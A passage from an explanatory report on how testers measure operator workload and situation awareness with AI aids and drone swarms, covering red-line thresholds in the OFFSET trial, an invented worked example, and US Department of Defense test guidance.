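If ratings varied as much as they do in the invented trial, the average difference across 24 pilots would have a standard error of 15.5/√24 = 3.2 points, and the researchers would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 10 points. But they would need to balance the order of the flights and which scenario each pilot flew with the assistant. If most pilots had the assistant in the easier scenario, it would look more helpful than it was. The published descriptions do not cover how the researchers handled this.

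The team used a moving simulator at Stanford for rare and cascading failures that would be too dangerous to stage in flight, so the flights probably cannot show how pilots would use the assistant in the worst emergencies. By January the researchers had a newer version that could speak and process images. Results for the first version may not apply to it, because a pilot has to look away from the instruments to read an iPad, while a voice competes with the radio.

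*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) reports a pilot exercise with four image analysts from the Brazilian Air Force. They completed the raw NASA-TLX after writing an intelligence report by hand but did not rate the same task with the AI aid, so the exercise provides only a baseline for a later comparison. Armies and navies have published very little workload or SA data from trials of real uncrewed vehicles. The soldiers in Mullins and Fiore's experiment, for example, fought simulated missions.

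### Red lines

A red line, the workload level above which an operator is classed as overloaded, would let testers identify overload without waiting for something to go wrong. In the OFFSET trial, the red line was an estimated workload of 60. Adams and colleagues took this value from earlier laboratory research on the workload-estimation algorithm and noted that it matched the limit in IMPRINT Pro, a program that predicts workload by adding up scores for the tasks a person is doing. It therefore marks where the earlier models classed workload as too high, but nobody had shown that swarm commanders start to fail at that level.

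The two limits of 60 also may not be on the same scale. The researchers rescaled their estimates so that 70.4, the highest total in their IMPRINT Pro model, became 100. If the program's limit applies to totals before rescaling, it corresponds to 60/70.4 × 100 = 85 on the trial's scale. The highest rescaled estimate in the trial was 70.2, so by that standard the commanders were never overloaded.

If the estimates followed a bell curve with the published averages and spreads, a limit of 55 would have put about 12% of them in overload, and a limit of 65 about 0.6%. The claim that commanders were rarely overloaded therefore depends heavily on the limit, which comes from other tasks.

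One commander did report feeling "red lined". The commander could not trust the software to separate real drones from virtual ones and had to pick out the virtual ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger staff in the launch area. In one shift that the researchers cite as an example of this problem, the algorithm recorded only about two minutes of overload. Selecting drones by hand was necessary only because the trial mixed real and virtual robots, so the test method may have caused some of the workload it was meant to measure.

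Testers can locate a red line more directly by raising demand until performance drops. Suppose operators in the invented trial supervise different numbers of aircraft, with these results:

| Aircraft | Average workload rating | Fuel warnings handled in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 98% |
| 4 | 48 | 97% |
| 6 | 62 | 90% |
| 8 | 75 | 65% |

If the commander requires operators to handle 95% of warnings in time, the red line is between 48 and 62. A straight line between those points puts it at:

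48 + (97 − 95)/(97 − 90) × (62 − 48) = 52

If the commander would accept 90%, the red line moves to 62, so the line depends on the commander's tolerance for failure as well as on the operators. The line is also an average, so it will not suit operators who habitually give high or low ratings.

Herbert Colle and Gary Reid used simulated air-to-ground missions to estimate a red line of about 40 out of 100 for SWAT, the scale with three ratings. Testers can't apply that figure directly to another questionnaire. The average NASA-TLX score in Hertzum's review was 42, so a limit of 40 would class a typical published task as overload. Even on the same scale, a limit may not carry over to a different task. Ratings are a poor guide to how much two jobs interfere, so two jobs that both need the eyes could cause failures at a rating that would be harmless if one of them used hearing. A red line is most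 useful for the task, operators and version of the scale that produced it, and testers should check it again when any of these changes.

### What official guidance asks for

The US Department of Defense (DoD) tests new systems in two main ways. Developmental tests check whether a design works and help engineers improve it, while operational tests check whether typical users can carry out their missions with it. In an instruction on testing software, DoD (2020) said that developmental tests should include actual operators performing complete scenarios in a controlled environment. OFFSET was a research programme with developers in command, so it would not have provided this kind of evidence.

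The Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) once encouraged testers to use established questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX, according to its 2017 memo *Survey Pre-Testing and Administration in OT&E*. The memo, which is no longer current, also set out how testers should try out surveys before using them. That is worth the effort in the field, where a confusing question can waste an expensive flight.

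The main guidance on operational tests of AI is now a manual from December 2024, in which DoD (2024) calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators" to inform a system's development. Test plans must include a strategy for evaluating how people and machines work together. Among other things, testers have to evaluate:

- whether users can predict and interpret what the system does
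- whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it
- how easy the system is to use
- how accurately and quickly the system responds

This list covers part of SA, since an operator who can predict what an aircraft will do next has some level 3 awareness of it, but it omits awareness of fuel, terrain and the enemy. The list also includes workload but defines it as how much work the system can handle. A tester could satisfy that requirement by counting how many images the software processes in an hour, without checking whether its operator was exhausted. The call for cognitive and physiological assessments partly makes up for this, but the list does not specify which measures to use or what result would be good enough.

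DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers developmental testing, describes testing of human-machine teaming and calibrated trust (trust that matches the system's reliability) as critical for avoiding costly redesign. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) acknowledges that the department's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming are not yet comprehensive or mature. Testers therefore have to choose and justify their own.

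They have even less guidance for the newest aids. The 2024 manual, as issued, does not apply to generative AI, so its procedures do not cover an assistant like the one in the Learjet.
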